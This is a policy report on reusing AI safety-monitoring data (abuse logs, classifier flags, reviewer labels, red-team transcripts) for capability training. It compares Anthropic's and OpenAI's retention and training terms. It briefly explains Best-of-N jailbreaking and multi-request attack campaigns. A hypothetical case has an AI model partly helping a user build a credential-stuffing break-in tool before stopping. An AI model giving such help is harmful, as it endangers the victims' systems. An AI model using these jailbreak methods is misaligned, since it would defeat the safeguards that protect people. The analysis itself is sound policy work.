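# Reusing safety monitoring data to train more capable AI models

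## What safety monitoring data is and what it could train

Safety monitoring data is the records an AI company gathers to detect or prevent harm. It includes the logs the company searches for abuse, the conversations its software or staff have marked as suspicious, the scores and labels attached to those conversations, and the transcripts of testers who try to make a model misbehave. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text, and these records are text, so a company could also use them to make its next model better at programming or research. Whether it should be free to do so depends partly on privacy and partly on how allowing it would affect the monitoring itself.

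### From conversation to label

Most of the monitoring process is automatic, and it starts with a log. By default, OpenAI keeps "abuse monitoring logs" for requests made through its API, which other companies' software uses to call its models. These logs may contain prompts, responses and data derived from them. OpenAI normally deletes the logs within 30 days.

Part of that derived data comes from a classifier, a model that scores content for likely misuse and can flag or block it. The output is a small set of scores and labels. In a sample result that OpenAI publishes for its moderation tool, one message gets 0.95 for hate, 0.12 for violence, 0.08 for self-harm and 0.03 for sexual content, along with a true-or-false value for each category and one for the whole message. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that run during a conversation. When one detects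 a likely attempt to write malware, Anthropic can give Claude extra instructions to steer its reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply.

A single score is seldom enough to establish that a customer is abusing a service. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, next looks at the customer's pattern of use: how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, and whether the behaviour looks intentional. Repeated jailbreak attempts (prompts built to get round a model's safeguards) are one sign of intent. Another language model may then check a sample of the flagged exchanges. If the result is too uncertain, an authorised employee reads the exchange and confirms or corrects the classification. After confirming abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing access.

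The employee's verdict is a label, and engineers need text with reliable human labels to train a classifier. Reviewers of ChatGPT conversations make a similar judgement. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), they consider the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. They then dismiss the flag, escalate the case for closer investigation, or find a violation that leads to a ban, which the user can appeal.

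A safety flag can delay a chat's deletion. In *How long do you store my data?*, a help page for consumer accounts, Anthropic promises to remove a chat from its storage systems within 30 days after the user deletes it. But if its systems have flagged the chat as a violation, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven.

Companies end up with several kinds of record:

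| Record | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Abuse monitoring log | Prompts, responses and data derived from them, whether or not anything looked wrong |
| Classifier score | A number for each category of harm, often with a flag |
| Flagged conversation | The text of a conversation that a classifier, a user report or a reviewer has marked as possibly harmful or against the rules |
| Reviewer's label | A staff member's verdict on the flag |
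| Activity summary | A model's short account of one exchange, or of everything one user has been doing |
| Red-team data | Prompts, responses and notes from people or programs trying to make a model misbehave so that the company can fix the fault |

A default log covers every request, so most of it is probably ordinary work by people who have done nothing wrong. Red-team data often comes from paid workers, some of whom may also produce other training material. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports hiring workers through outside platforms both for adversarial testing and for "preference selection" (choosing the better of several answers).

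### Why companies now hold more of it

Activity summaries exist because some misuse can't be seen in any single exchange. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues at Anthropic give the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm that defrauds advertisers. The team had a model condense each exchange to a few hundred tokens (a token is a short chunk of text, often part of a word) and then summarise hundreds of those summaries together. Staff compared the exchange summaries with the originals and found that 96% were accurate enough to judge harm and 98% were complete enough. The system also flagged attempts to buy explosive precursors, which nobody had listed among the harms to look for. The method works only if the company still has the earlier exchanges.

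Missing such patterns can do more harm now that models are more capable. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* cites espionage and extortion campaigns spread over many requests, as well as Best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one gets through. For its strongest models, Anthropic now keeps traffic for 30 days, even from business customers that had zero data retention (ZDR), a contract term under which a provider does not keep prompts or responses after processing a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes the same problem, but Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI is testing a way to look for patterns without retaining the data.

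Over the same period, companies have made more use of real conversations as training material. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says the company's models have improved partly through "exposure to real-world problems and data", and OpenAI trains on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out. In 2025 Anthropic switched its consumer service from opt-in to opt-out training (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). So the stock of conversations kept for safety has grown while the commercial reasons to train on conversations have become stronger.

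### Where conversations enter training

Training a general model begins with pre-training, in which the developer cuts an enormous amount of text into tokens and adjusts the model until it predicts the next token well. The resulting model has learned a great deal about language and the world but is a poor assistant. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on chosen examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers to a prompt, the answers are scored, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores may come from people, from a "reward model" that imitates people's ratings, or, for code, from a program that checks whether the code works.

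A user's conversation can enter at any of these stages. It can serve as plain text in pre-training, a good reply in it can become a fine-tuning example, and a user's request can become a reinforcement learning task, with the user's reaction helping to indicate which answer was better. Under Anthropic's policy on training data, a chat can become training material if the user submitted feedback, the user opted in, or the company flagged the chat for violating its usage policy. Anthropic may also use the same material at more than one stage and for later models. Yet Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure for the European Union about Claude Opus 5, lists feedback, chats whose users allowed the use, and data from Anthropic employees' use of internal models, but does not mention flagged chats. The two documents are compatible if flagged chats trained only classifiers,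 or trained other models, but an outsider cannot tell from them which is true.

That uncertainty is about the distinction between safety training and capability training. Safety training is meant to make a classifier detect misuse better or a model behave less harmfully. Capability training is meant to make a general model better at tasks such as coding, reasoning or research. The two differ in purpose, and the same text can be used for both.

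### One session, five uses

In a hypothetical case, a programmer and an AI model work on a tool that lists the machines on an office network and reports which ones run outdated software. Over sixty messages, they fix a crash, speed up a slow loop and write a set of tests. The programmer then asks for a version that tries stolen passwords on another firm's machines and hides the traces. The model helps with part of this before stopping. A classifier flags the session, and a reviewer labels it an attempted break-in. The AI company now has one record, containing the messages, the classifier's score and the reviewer's label, which it could use in five ways.

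It could ban the programmer. Staff would read the session as evidence and close the account. No model would change, and nearly everyone would call this enforcement.

The conversation could train a classifier. Its last few messages would help the classifier recognize attacks, and its first sixty, which are legitimate programming, would help it avoid false alarms about other people's network tools. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes both benefits of monitoring, as well as a technique in which a language model writes many variants of an observed attack so that a classifier learns to block the whole family. ConductAtlas' *Classifier Regular Update Requirement* (2026) records a commitment in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in July 2026, to update classifiers regularly with data from monitoring, bug bounties and red-teaming. This is the clearest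 case of safety training, as long as the classifier is used only as a classifier. Anthropic makes some of its classifiers by fine-tuning Claude models, so meeting that condition depends on the company keeping them separate from its other Claude models.

The data could train the main model to refuse. Engineers would cut the session at the message where it turned from debugging to a break-in, supply the refusal that the model should have given, and train towards that. Anthropic reports that flagged problems can lead it to change the reward models it uses in training. This use is hard to classify because the aim is safety but the model that changes is the general one. To refuse well, the model has to distinguish a break-in from a security test that the network's owner has authorised, which requires learning something about security. The classification also depends on how much of the session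 the engineers include, since training on all of it would teach the sixty messages of debugging too. Company wording can leave the purpose unclear. In an older version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*, since replaced, flagged content went to "trust and safety classification models and internal generative models". The last three words could describe a tool that writes practice attacks for the safety team, or a research version of Claude.

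Engineers could use the session to test the next model by replaying it up to the turning point and recording whether the model refuses. Anthropic's pre-release checks already include tests on malicious requests to coding agents. Strictly, a test is neither safety training nor capability training, because it doesn't train the model. But this use is also hard to classify, because the session indirectly shapes the model if engineers keep adjusting the model until it passes. The first sixty messages would also make a decent test of coding ability.

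Engineers could instead use the session to train the next model to code better, which is clearly capability training. They would discard the attack and keep the rest of the session, which contains a real bug, some failed repairs, a successful one, and the user's response to each. They could fine-tune the model on the successful repair, or turn the bug into a reinforcement learning task and score the answers with the session's own tests.

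The record is identical in all five cases. Nobody inspecting the stored session could tell which of them the company had in mind.

### Four possible rules

A company or a legislature could draw the line on reusing safety monitoring data in at least four places, and there is a serious policy argument for each. European law already restricts the choice through purpose limitation, the principle that a company may not use personal data for a purpose incompatible with the one it stated when collecting the data.

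Under a monitoring-only rule, the company may use safety monitoring data for investigation and enforcement, but not to train any model. Most users cannot use the service without being monitored, so the company should use the data only as monitoring requires. The rule is also simple to apply because nobody has to argue about what a training run was for. Microsoft's terms for its Azure-hosted models come close to this rule. Microsoft keeps exchanges for human review in a separate store with restricted access, and it does not train generative foundation models on customers' prompts without their permission.

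A safety-training rule also allows safety training on monitoring data, but not capability training. Attackers change their methods, and the attacks that got past a classifier are the best evidence of what it misses. If a company may read these attacks but not train on them, it has to leave future victims less protected than it could. Safety training on them also serves the purpose for which the company collected the data. Anthropic's older policy had a clause like this, which allowed the company to train models for its trust and safety team on flagged chats.

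A separate-consent rule would allow capability training only on data from people who specifically agreed to that use. The programmer's colleague might gladly donate an afternoon of debugging, while a lawyer with a client's files in the chat would not, and accepting general terms does not show whether a person would agree. The closest existing practice is probably OpenAI's policy for its API, under which the company does not train on customers' data unless they opt in. But that choice covers data sharing in general, and the customer is often an employer or a software firm, so the person typing may never see it.

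A general-reuse rule lets the company use safety monitoring data for any training that its general terms permit. Its defenders can argue that companies already train on ordinary chats, and that if a user has accepted this, it would be odd to protect a conversation flagged as suspicious more than an ordinary one. They can add that capability and safety improvements are hard to separate, and OpenAI itself presents them together when it tells users that shared content helps "general capabilities and safety".

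Applied to the programmer's session, the rules come out as follows:

| Rule | Ban the account | Train a classifier | Train the main model to refuse | Test the next model | Train the next model to code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring-only | Yes | No | No | Unclear | No |
| Safety-training | Yes | Yes | Yes, if this counts as safety training | Probably, for tests of refusal | No |
| Separate-consent | Yes | Yes | Yes, if this counts as safety training; otherwise with specific consent | Probably, for tests of refusal | Only with specific consent |
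| General-reuse | Yes | If the terms permit | If the terms permit | Probably | If the terms permit |

The doubtful entries are in the columns for refusals and tests. The text of a safety-training or separate-consent rule has to settle both kinds of entry. Otherwise, a company that wanted the sixty messages of debugging could train on the entire session and call it refusal training.

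## What chatbot makers' consumer policies allow with flagged chats

Consumers who use Claude or ChatGPT agree to the company's rules on training when they accept its terms and privacy policy. Anthropic's rules include a safety exception, which lets the company train on flagged conversations even when the user has opted out. OpenAI's help pages on training do not mention flagged conversations. Business customers of both companies have separate contracts with different rules.

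### How Anthropic's exception grew

The earliest version, in Anthropic's privacy policy of July 2023, was narrow. Anthropic usually trained on users' prompts only with their authorisation, but it needed no permission to train "our classification models for trust and safety purposes" ("trust and safety" is the industry's term for policing misuse). Suppose the programmer in the earlier example, whose session turned from debugging into a break-in, had used Claude that year. Anthropic could have trained a classifier on the session without the programmer's authorisation, but would have needed that authorisation to train Claude itself on it.

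A later, undated policy probably predates December 2024, because it lacks a notice on model training that Anthropic introduced that month. In it, Anthropic promised not to train on chats unless the user opted in, the user reported the material, or the company had flagged the conversation for review. It could use flagged conversations to get better at detecting and punishing violations, "including training models for use by our Trust and Safety team". The same exception appears in Anthropic's policies of December 17, 2024 and February 19, 2025. Similarly, under an older version of the consumer terms, Anthropic would train on non-public material only if the user had given feedback on it or the company had flagged it.

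These policies also named the kinds of model that flagged chats could train. The undated policy listed "trust and safety classification models and internal generative models", and the generative models could include a research version of Claude, as noted earlier. From December 2024 the phrase was "trust and safety internal classification and generative models". In this version, "trust and safety" seems to describe both kinds, so the generative models are more likely to be the safety team's own tools. Anthropic's change log, *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026), lists no change that December in how the company used flagged chats, so Anthropic may have seen the new phrase as a tidier description of the same practice.

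The larger change came in 2025, when Anthropic switched from opt-in to opt-out training. It announced the switch on August 28 in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), and the new rules took effect on October 8, postponed from September 28. The older policies already let the company train on a flagged chat if the user had never given permission, and the new ones let it do so even if the user has refused.

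The exception's purposes also expanded to include research. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), the company "will use Materials" (the user's prompts and Claude's responses) "for model training" even after a user opts out, if it has flagged them for safety review. The stated purposes are detecting harmful content, enforcing Anthropic's policies, and advancing its safety research. The separate 2025 version for residents of Switzerland and the European Economic Area contains the same sentence.

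The privacy policy has a slightly softer version, with "model improvement" in place of "model training" and "AI safety research" in place of "our safety research". A side-by-side comparison by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, shows the same exception in the policy of January 12, 2026, before the current policy took effect on July 8, 2026. Anthropic describes the January changes in its log as minor ones about health data and regional disclosures, so the wording probably dates from the autumn of 2025, when Wheeler recorded that Anthropic might still process flagged content after an opt-out.

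PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* (2026) called the July 2026 revision the most substantive since September 2025. The revision made only modest changes for flagged chats. The policy already covered content flagged for potentially violating the usage policy, and it now also covers content flagged as harmful, whether or not the user broke a rule. A chat about an abusive relationship or a suicidal friend could plausibly fall into the new category.

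| In force | Ordinary chats | Flagged chats |
|---|---|---|
| July 8, 2023 | Training usually needs the user's authorisation | May train trust and safety classifiers |
| Undated, probably before December 2024 | No training unless the user opts in or reports the material | May train models for the Trust and Safety team, including "internal generative models" |
| December 17, 2024 and February 19, 2025 | Same | May train models for the Trust and Safety team, both classifiers and generative models |
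| October 8, 2025 (consumer terms) | Training unless the user opts out | "Model training" despite an opt-out, for detection, enforcement or safety research |
| January 12, 2026 | Same | "Model improvement" despite an opt-out, for the same purposes |
| July 8, 2026 | Same | Same, and a flag for harmful content is enough |

Users who relied on Anthropic's summaries would have missed most of this. None of the summaries in the change log, including the one for September 2025, mentions the safety exception. In July 2026 the company told users that "you can control whether your conversations are used to improve Anthropic's AI models", which is true of most conversations but not of flagged ones.

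### What the current wording permits

Under the older exception, only the Trust and Safety team could use the trained model, whereas the current exception restricts the purpose of the training. A restriction on users is easier to check, because a purpose depends on what the company intended, and one training run can have several purposes.

If the programmer had opted out, Anthropic could still train a classifier on the attack under the older wording. Training Claude to refuse such attacks would have been hard to justify, because Claude is a product for customers. It is much easier to justify under the current wording, because a model that refuses to help with break-ins helps to enforce the usage policy, and the engineers could also call their work safety research. They could not openly use the sixty messages of debugging to make Claude a better programmer, since that is not one of the listed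 purposes.

The clause might indirectly allow some use of flagged chats to train more capable models. Anthropic builds some of its classifiers by fine-tuning Claude models, so it could argue that training Claude to understand hacking better would improve those classifiers. The term "safety research" is even broader. It could cover studying how attackers get around safeguards, which few people would object to, but also training a model to do safety research itself, which requires skill in programming and mathematics. There is no evidence that Anthropic has used flagged chats in this way, but the clause does not clearly rule it out.

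The sentence is also grammatically ambiguous. Anthropic will use chats for model improvement when they are "flagged for safety review to improve our ability to detect harmful content", followed by the other purposes. That list could describe what the company may do with the chats, or only why it reviews them, in which case the clause puts no limit on the training. The older policies were clearer because the purposes followed the words "in which case we may use or analyze them to improve", which referred to the use. The reading that limits the training is more sensible, because a company that wanted no limit would have had little reason to list purposes, but Anthropic could remove the doubt by rewriting the sentence.

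The wording also changed from "may use" to "will use". A company that says it "may" use chats might never do so. "Will" is closer to a description of what the company does, so it is likely that some Anthropic model trains on flagged chats from people who opted out, though the wording doesn't specify which model. The European disclosure for Claude Opus 5 does not list flagged chats, which is some evidence that they were not used to train that model, but the disclosure does not cover Anthropic's other models.

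### Anthropic's help page and its policy for non-users

Two other Anthropic documents give different answers. *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, a help page for consumers, still had the older, narrower exception in August 2026. Under that exception, Anthropic may use flagged chats to improve detection and enforcement, "including training models for use by our Safeguards team" (apparently a newer name for Trust and Safety), but the page does not mention safety research. A few lines above the exception, the page tells users that "you maintain full control".

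Perhaps nobody updated the help page when the terms changed. Or perhaps the page describes what Anthropic really does, and the lawyers wrote the terms to allow more than the engineers do. In that case, Anthropic could easily change the terms to match the page, which would give users a much clearer promise.

Read as a whole, however, Anthropic's policy for non-users would permit the company to use flagged chats in pre-training Claude. The policy covers people who have no account but whose details appear in training data, such as a colleague named in a chat. It lists flagged chats among the sources of training data and allows Anthropic to use personal information from any of those sources at every stage, from pre-training through refinement and safety testing to published research. It describes the resulting models as "general-purpose models used for tasks like conversation, writing, coding".

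That is probably more than Anthropic meant. The policy treats web pages, purchased datasets and users' chats together, and its drafters may not have considered flagged chats specifically. Lawyers also tend to let a specific clause override a general one, which would favour the safety exception with its three purposes. But a user who wants to know whether a flagged chat can be used to train Claude has to compare four documents that disagree, one of which is addressed to people who are not users.

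### How long Anthropic keeps flagged chats

Anthropic can keep a flagged chat for up to two years, even if the user deletes it, and the chat's classifier scores for up to seven. If the user allows training, the company can keep a de-identified copy for up to five years. It also keeps feedback for five years.

None of these periods is a firm maximum. Anthropic may keep any chat longer if needed to combat violations of its usage policy, and may keep anonymised or de-identified data longer for research or statistics. It also doesn't specify how long it keeps a flagged chat from an opted-out user once engineers have copied it into a training set. The two-year limit may apply to the copy, but under the policy for non-users, how long Anthropic keeps training data depends partly on how long the models trained on it stay in service, which could be more than two years.

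Anthropic separates flagged content from the user's ID before training on it, but this does not make the content anonymous. The company can reconnect the two to enforce its rules, and a name or a client's address that the user typed may still be in the text unless a filter catches it. In July 2026 Anthropic added a promise not to re-identify de-identified data except as the law permits, but it can still do so to enforce its usage policy, and can now also do so to enforce its terms of service.

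Anthropic's promises about deleted and Incognito chats also conflict with the safety exception in its privacy policy. The company promises not to train future models on chats a user has deleted, and not to use Incognito chats to improve Claude, with no exception to either promise for flagged chats. But the safety exception covers users' prompts and Claude's responses in general, and does not exclude deleted or Incognito chats. If a classifier flags an Incognito chat, the user cannot tell which rule applies.

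### Flagged chats from users who never opted out

The safety exception affects only people who have opted out. Anthropic's general permission lets it use everyone else's prompts and Claude's responses to them "to train and improve Anthropic AI models". That wording does not exclude flagged chats. So if the programmer had not opted out, Anthropic could use the sixty messages of debugging to make Claude a better programmer, whether or not the session was flagged.

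Many users are probably in this position. When Anthropic introduced the choice in 2025, it showed existing users a pop-up window with the training switch already set to "On", according to *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts* (Field, 2025). Anthropic told users that taking part would make its detection of harmful content more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations, and would also help future models with "coding, analysis, and reasoning". Because one switch covers both uses, users can't choose to help with detection but not with capability training.

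Anthropic may nevertheless keep flagged chats out of general training. Working malware is poor material for a model that should refuse to write it, and the company already filters or obscures sensitive data. But engineers could remove the harmful part of a session and keep the rest, and Anthropic does not commit to discarding the rest in its consumer terms or on its help page. Under the four rules set out earlier, Anthropic's published policy amounts to a general-reuse rule for users who have not opted out, and something close to a safety-training rule for users who have.

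### OpenAI's opt-out and its silence on flags

OpenAI also trains on consumer conversations by default. Users can opt out through a privacy portal or in ChatGPT's settings, after which "new conversations will not be used to train our models". This promise does not cover earlier conversations. Anthropic users who turn training off also withdraw their old chats from future training, but not from runs in progress or finished models.

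ChatGPT users can also open a Temporary Chat, which stays out of their history and isn't used for training. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a separate setting that controls whether OpenAI may train on "full environments". Changing the settings in ChatGPT, including opting out of training, does not affect it.

If a user who has opted out of training clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on one answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Anthropic has a similar rule. Both companies can defend it on the ground that the user chose to send feedback, though many users probably do not realise that one click shares the whole conversation. That defence does not apply to safety flags, because a classifier can flag a chat without any choice by the user, who may never find out.

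Taken literally, OpenAI's promise is stricter than Anthropic's. A classifier is a model too, so OpenAI could not train even a classifier on new conversations from users who have opted out, flagged or not. This would be a monitoring-only rule for those users. It is unclear from the help pages whether OpenAI follows such a rule. It may do so and get enough examples of misuse from other users and from red-teaming. Or "our models" may mean only the models it offers to customers, and OpenAI may train classifiers on these chats.

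OpenAI has stated clear limits on the use of other user data. During its dispute with the *New York Times* over access to users' data, OpenAI put some user data from April to September 2025 into secure storage. It told users that only a small, audited legal and security team could open this data, and that the company could use it only to meet legal obligations. A similar statement about flagged chats would tell users who may see them and which models may be trained on them.

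| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Does a flag extend storage? | Yes, up to two years for the text and seven for the scores | The help pages on training give no period |
| May a flagged chat train a classifier? | Yes | Yes, unless the user has opted out; after that, apparently not |
| May it train the main model? | Yes, unless the user has opted out; after that, possibly, for safety purposes | Yes, unless the user has opted out; after that, no |
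| Does an opt-out cover flagged chats? | Only in part | Apparently yes, unless the user gives feedback |

### The wider industry

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford compared the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, using questions based mainly on California's consumer privacy law. All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some appeared to keep the chats indefinitely. King and colleagues also found that the policies often lacked essential information about what the companies did.

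Like any reading of Anthropic's terms, the study shows only what a company has reserved the right to do, which may not match its practice. The study's finding about defaults is still relevant to flagged chats, because a company that trains on chats by default and does not set flagged ones apart can train on them under its general permission. It needs a safety exception only once a user opts out.

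### Project Lily

In September 2026, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, an article for the technology news site 404 Media, that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that the chats could include sensitive personal information. Cox relied on leaked internal documents and on real prompts that the site had seen. According to Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, OpenAI pays contractors to do this work. Constantin also asked whether OpenAI had met its duty under European law to tell users.

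Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) reported that the contractors receive anonymised conversations and that OpenAI acknowledges some sensitive information may remain visible. The company's acknowledgement is stronger evidence than the press reports behind the figure of "hundreds" of contractors. The outlet also calls the reviews secret, which is debatable. OpenAI tells users that it trains on their conversations and tries to reduce the personal information in its training data, but its help pages on training do not mention that contractors may read those conversations.

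These accounts describe a programme for improving and evaluating models, separate from abuse monitoring, so they are not evidence that OpenAI reuses flagged chats. But OpenAI's admission suggests that removing a user's identity can leave sensitive details in the text, which matters because Anthropic relies on de-identification when it trains on flagged chats.

The reports also differ on the purpose of the reviews. Cox wrote that they were for improving the models, while Tech Times UK wrote that they were for evaluating them. Both could be accurate, because OpenAI could use a contractor's rating of an answer to measure a finished model or to train a reward model, which is then used to train the next one.

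## Thirty-day logs for Anthropic's strongest models and the alternatives to them

Business customers can get terms that consumers cannot, and the strictest of these has been ZDR. Under ZDR, the provider discards prompts and responses after answering, so it can't train on them or search them for misuse later. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 without offering ZDR for either. Businesses using either model had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and Claude's responses for 30 days. Within three months, OpenAI and then Anthropic announced systems meant to search for misuse while leaving the text under the customer's control.

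### The June rule

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards, mainly for cybersecurity and biology, and is generally available, while Mythos 5 is for approved partners. Anthropic calls both "covered models". According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a model qualifies when its capabilities are well beyond those of earlier models and would make misuse more dangerous. Anthropic has added each new release to the list, with the 5.1 versions added on August 31 and the 5.2 versions on November 9.

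The rule changed nothing for consumers, whose chats Anthropic already kept, or for businesses without ZDR. A business with ZDR can switch retention on for one workspace, a part of its account with its own settings. A bank, for example, could try Fable 5 in one workspace and keep ZDR in the others, where its staff would use older models. The rule also applies to customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, although logs from Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud stay in those companies' clouds. The research firm Forrester told its clients in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) that the requirement overrode existing zero-retention agreements for this traffic, with no way to opt out.

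Anthropic's reason was that a safety check compatible with ZDR examines each request without keeping a record of it. Best-of-N jailbreaking exploits this by trying many variations of a forbidden prompt. Suppose each variation has a 1% chance of getting through, independently of the others. Then 300 attempts have about a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Anyone searching a log would notice 300 nearly identical prompts, but a check that keeps no record can only evaluate each one separately.

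Espionage and extortion campaigns are harder to spot because the requests may not resemble each other. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example that Axios published. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either question could come from a student, but together they might be preparation for an attack. OpenAI and Anthropic agree that requests need to be compared over time, but they have disagreed about who should hold the text of those requests in the meantime.

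Forrester also observed that a White House executive order on sharing new models with the government before release includes a 30-day period, and called safety monitoring and potential government visibility "adjacent concepts". The match is weak evidence of a connection, because the order, as Forrester describes it, concerns models rather than customers' prompts, and OpenAI keeps its ordinary API logs for 30 days too.

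### The promise not to train

Anthropic promised in its launch announcement not to use the retained data "to train new Claude models" or for "any non-safety-related purpose". A commenter quoted the passage in lebovic's *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News. Forrester reported both parts of the promise that week, and Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* reported the part about training. Anthropic also promised to log all human access to the data and to delete it after 30 days "in almost all cases". It planned to use the data to defend against new kinds of attack and to reduce false alarms.

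Suppose the programmer from the earlier example had been working for a business that gave up ZDR to use Fable 5. Anthropic could ban the account, but it could not train Claude on the sixty messages of debugging, or even train Claude to refuse the break-in, because the June promise rules out using the data to train new Claude models for any purpose. For the main model, the promise is therefore stricter than a rule that allows training only for safety. Anthropic also could not use the debugging to test how well its next model writes code, because that is not a safety purpose. It could probably train a classifier, since reducing false alarms usually means retraining the classifier that raised them.

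The promise is ambiguous in two ways. First, a classifier that Anthropic builds from Claude is arguably a "new Claude model", in which case the promise would forbid one of the uses that Anthropic gave as a reason for keeping the data. Anthropic therefore probably meant only the models it offers as Claude. Second, the promise followed a sentence about "all traffic" on the new models. Taken literally, that includes consumers' chats with Fable 5, on which Anthropic's consumer terms allow training by default. The promise more likely covers only the data that Anthropic keeps because of the new rule.

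### How the support page changed

A customer checking the promise would probably look at Anthropic's support page on retention. The promise does not appear in the version lebovic linked to in June, in Anthropic's revision from before Fable 5.1, or in the current text, which dates from after the release of Fable 5.2. The other commitments on the page have become looser.

| | June 9 | Before Fable 5.1 | After Fable 5.2 |
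|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of retention | "Trust and safety purposes" | "To support our safety work" | Same |
| When staff may read content | When flagged for potential serious harm, or at the customer's written request | Only through a controlled path, "for example" when flagged for potential harm | Same |
| Reviewers' tools | Prevent export, copying and downloading | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
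| Reasons to keep content past 30 days | A safety investigation or a legal duty | A flag from an automated system or a legal duty | Same |
| Technical white paper | Cited | Cited | Not cited |
| Promise not to train | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The most important change is in the reasons for longer storage. The June text, read naturally, let Anthropic keep a conversation longer only if someone was investigating. Under the later text, a mistaken flag from a classifier is enough. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years under its general policy. The *Covered Models* page still has the older exception for a safety investigation, so Anthropic's two current pages are inconsistent.

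The missing sentence about reviewers' tools matters for training because a reviewer who cannot copy a conversation cannot add it to a training set. Anthropic may well use the same tools as before and have removed the sentence to shorten the page, but customers can no longer hold the company to it. "Safety work" is also broader than "trust and safety" and could include safety research, which Anthropic's consumer terms now list as a purpose of training on flagged chats.

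In September, Anthropic wrote in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it "has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission, and never will". In some respects this is stronger than the June promise. It covers all enterprise data, has no time limit, and is not limited to new Claude models, so it could also rule out training classifiers. But it applies only to training and omits the June commitment not to use the data for any other commercial purpose. It also depends on what counts as explicit permission, which a large customer might give in a contract clause without its employees knowing.

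Anthropic does not withdraw the June promise in any of these later texts, but it no longer states the promise as plainly where a customer would look. The *Covered Models* page refers readers to the company's Privacy Center for how it uses retained data. Adding one sentence to the support page would fix this.

### The customers' objections

Most of the objections were about storing data rather than training on it. Commenters on Hacker News pointed out that a coding agent can send a business's entire codebase to the model, so 30 days of logs might contain all of it. One had relied on a contract with Amazon and did not want to depend on Anthropic's security as well. Others worried about confidentiality agreements with their own clients. Two wrote that their employers would not allow the new models. Anonymous comments like these cannot show how many customers shared the objections.

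One commenter, dannyw, described how Anthropic could interpret the safety purpose too broadly. It might build an overly broad classifier to detect use in unsupported countries, flag anything written in Mandarin, keep the flagged text indefinitely, and search it for new machine learning techniques. Searching for techniques to use in its own products is not a safety purpose, so it would break the June promise, but the customer would have no way of finding out.

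Mentat's *Zero, with an asterisk* reports that Microsoft, which resells Claude, told its employees the day after Fable 5's release not to use the model for work. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles it keeps secret, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have logged the questions. The DeepLearning.AI article reports that many businesses turned the model down.

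Regulated businesses had a more practical difficulty, which Anthropic itself later described. If a bank lets another company store its data, it may have to notify all its customers and change its contracts. Rules also limit who may read privileged legal documents, non-public information or drug-safety reports, and an Anthropic reviewer might not be among those allowed.

The rule also had defenders. On Anthropic's June page, Fermin Serna, security chief of the data company Databricks, "strongly" supported the initiative, and the security chief of Stripe, a payments company, praised the transparency about data handling. Both companies have since taken an interest in the alternatives. Databricks was among the first to test OpenAI's system, and Stripe told Anthropic that it would keep its conversation logs in its own Amazon cloud environment. They may still think the June rule was justified,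 but they would evidently rather not have the provider hold the logs.

A promise not to train on the logs could not have answered these objections, because a thief or a court can obtain any log that exists. In the *New York Times* lawsuit, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would normally have deleted. OpenAI told its zero data retention (ZDR) customers that the order did not affect them because it had never kept their data.

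In an August risk report, Anthropic said it expected the rule to be unpopular and to "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", but considered it essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests. About a week later, on August 19, OpenAI announced that it would not adopt such a rule.

### OpenAI's ordinary logs

OpenAI's system builds on the way it already handles data from its API. OpenAI publishes a table that lists each of the API's services and has one column for training and another for abuse monitoring. Some of its rows, in plainer terms, are these:

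| Service | Data used for training | Kept in abuse monitoring logs | Kept so that the service works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat completions | No | 30 days | Nothing, with some exceptions |
| Stored conversations | No | Until deleted | Until deleted |
| Fine-tuning jobs | No | 30 days | Until deleted |
| Speech transcription | No | Nothing | Nothing |
| Moderation (scoring text for harm) | No | Nothing | Nothing |

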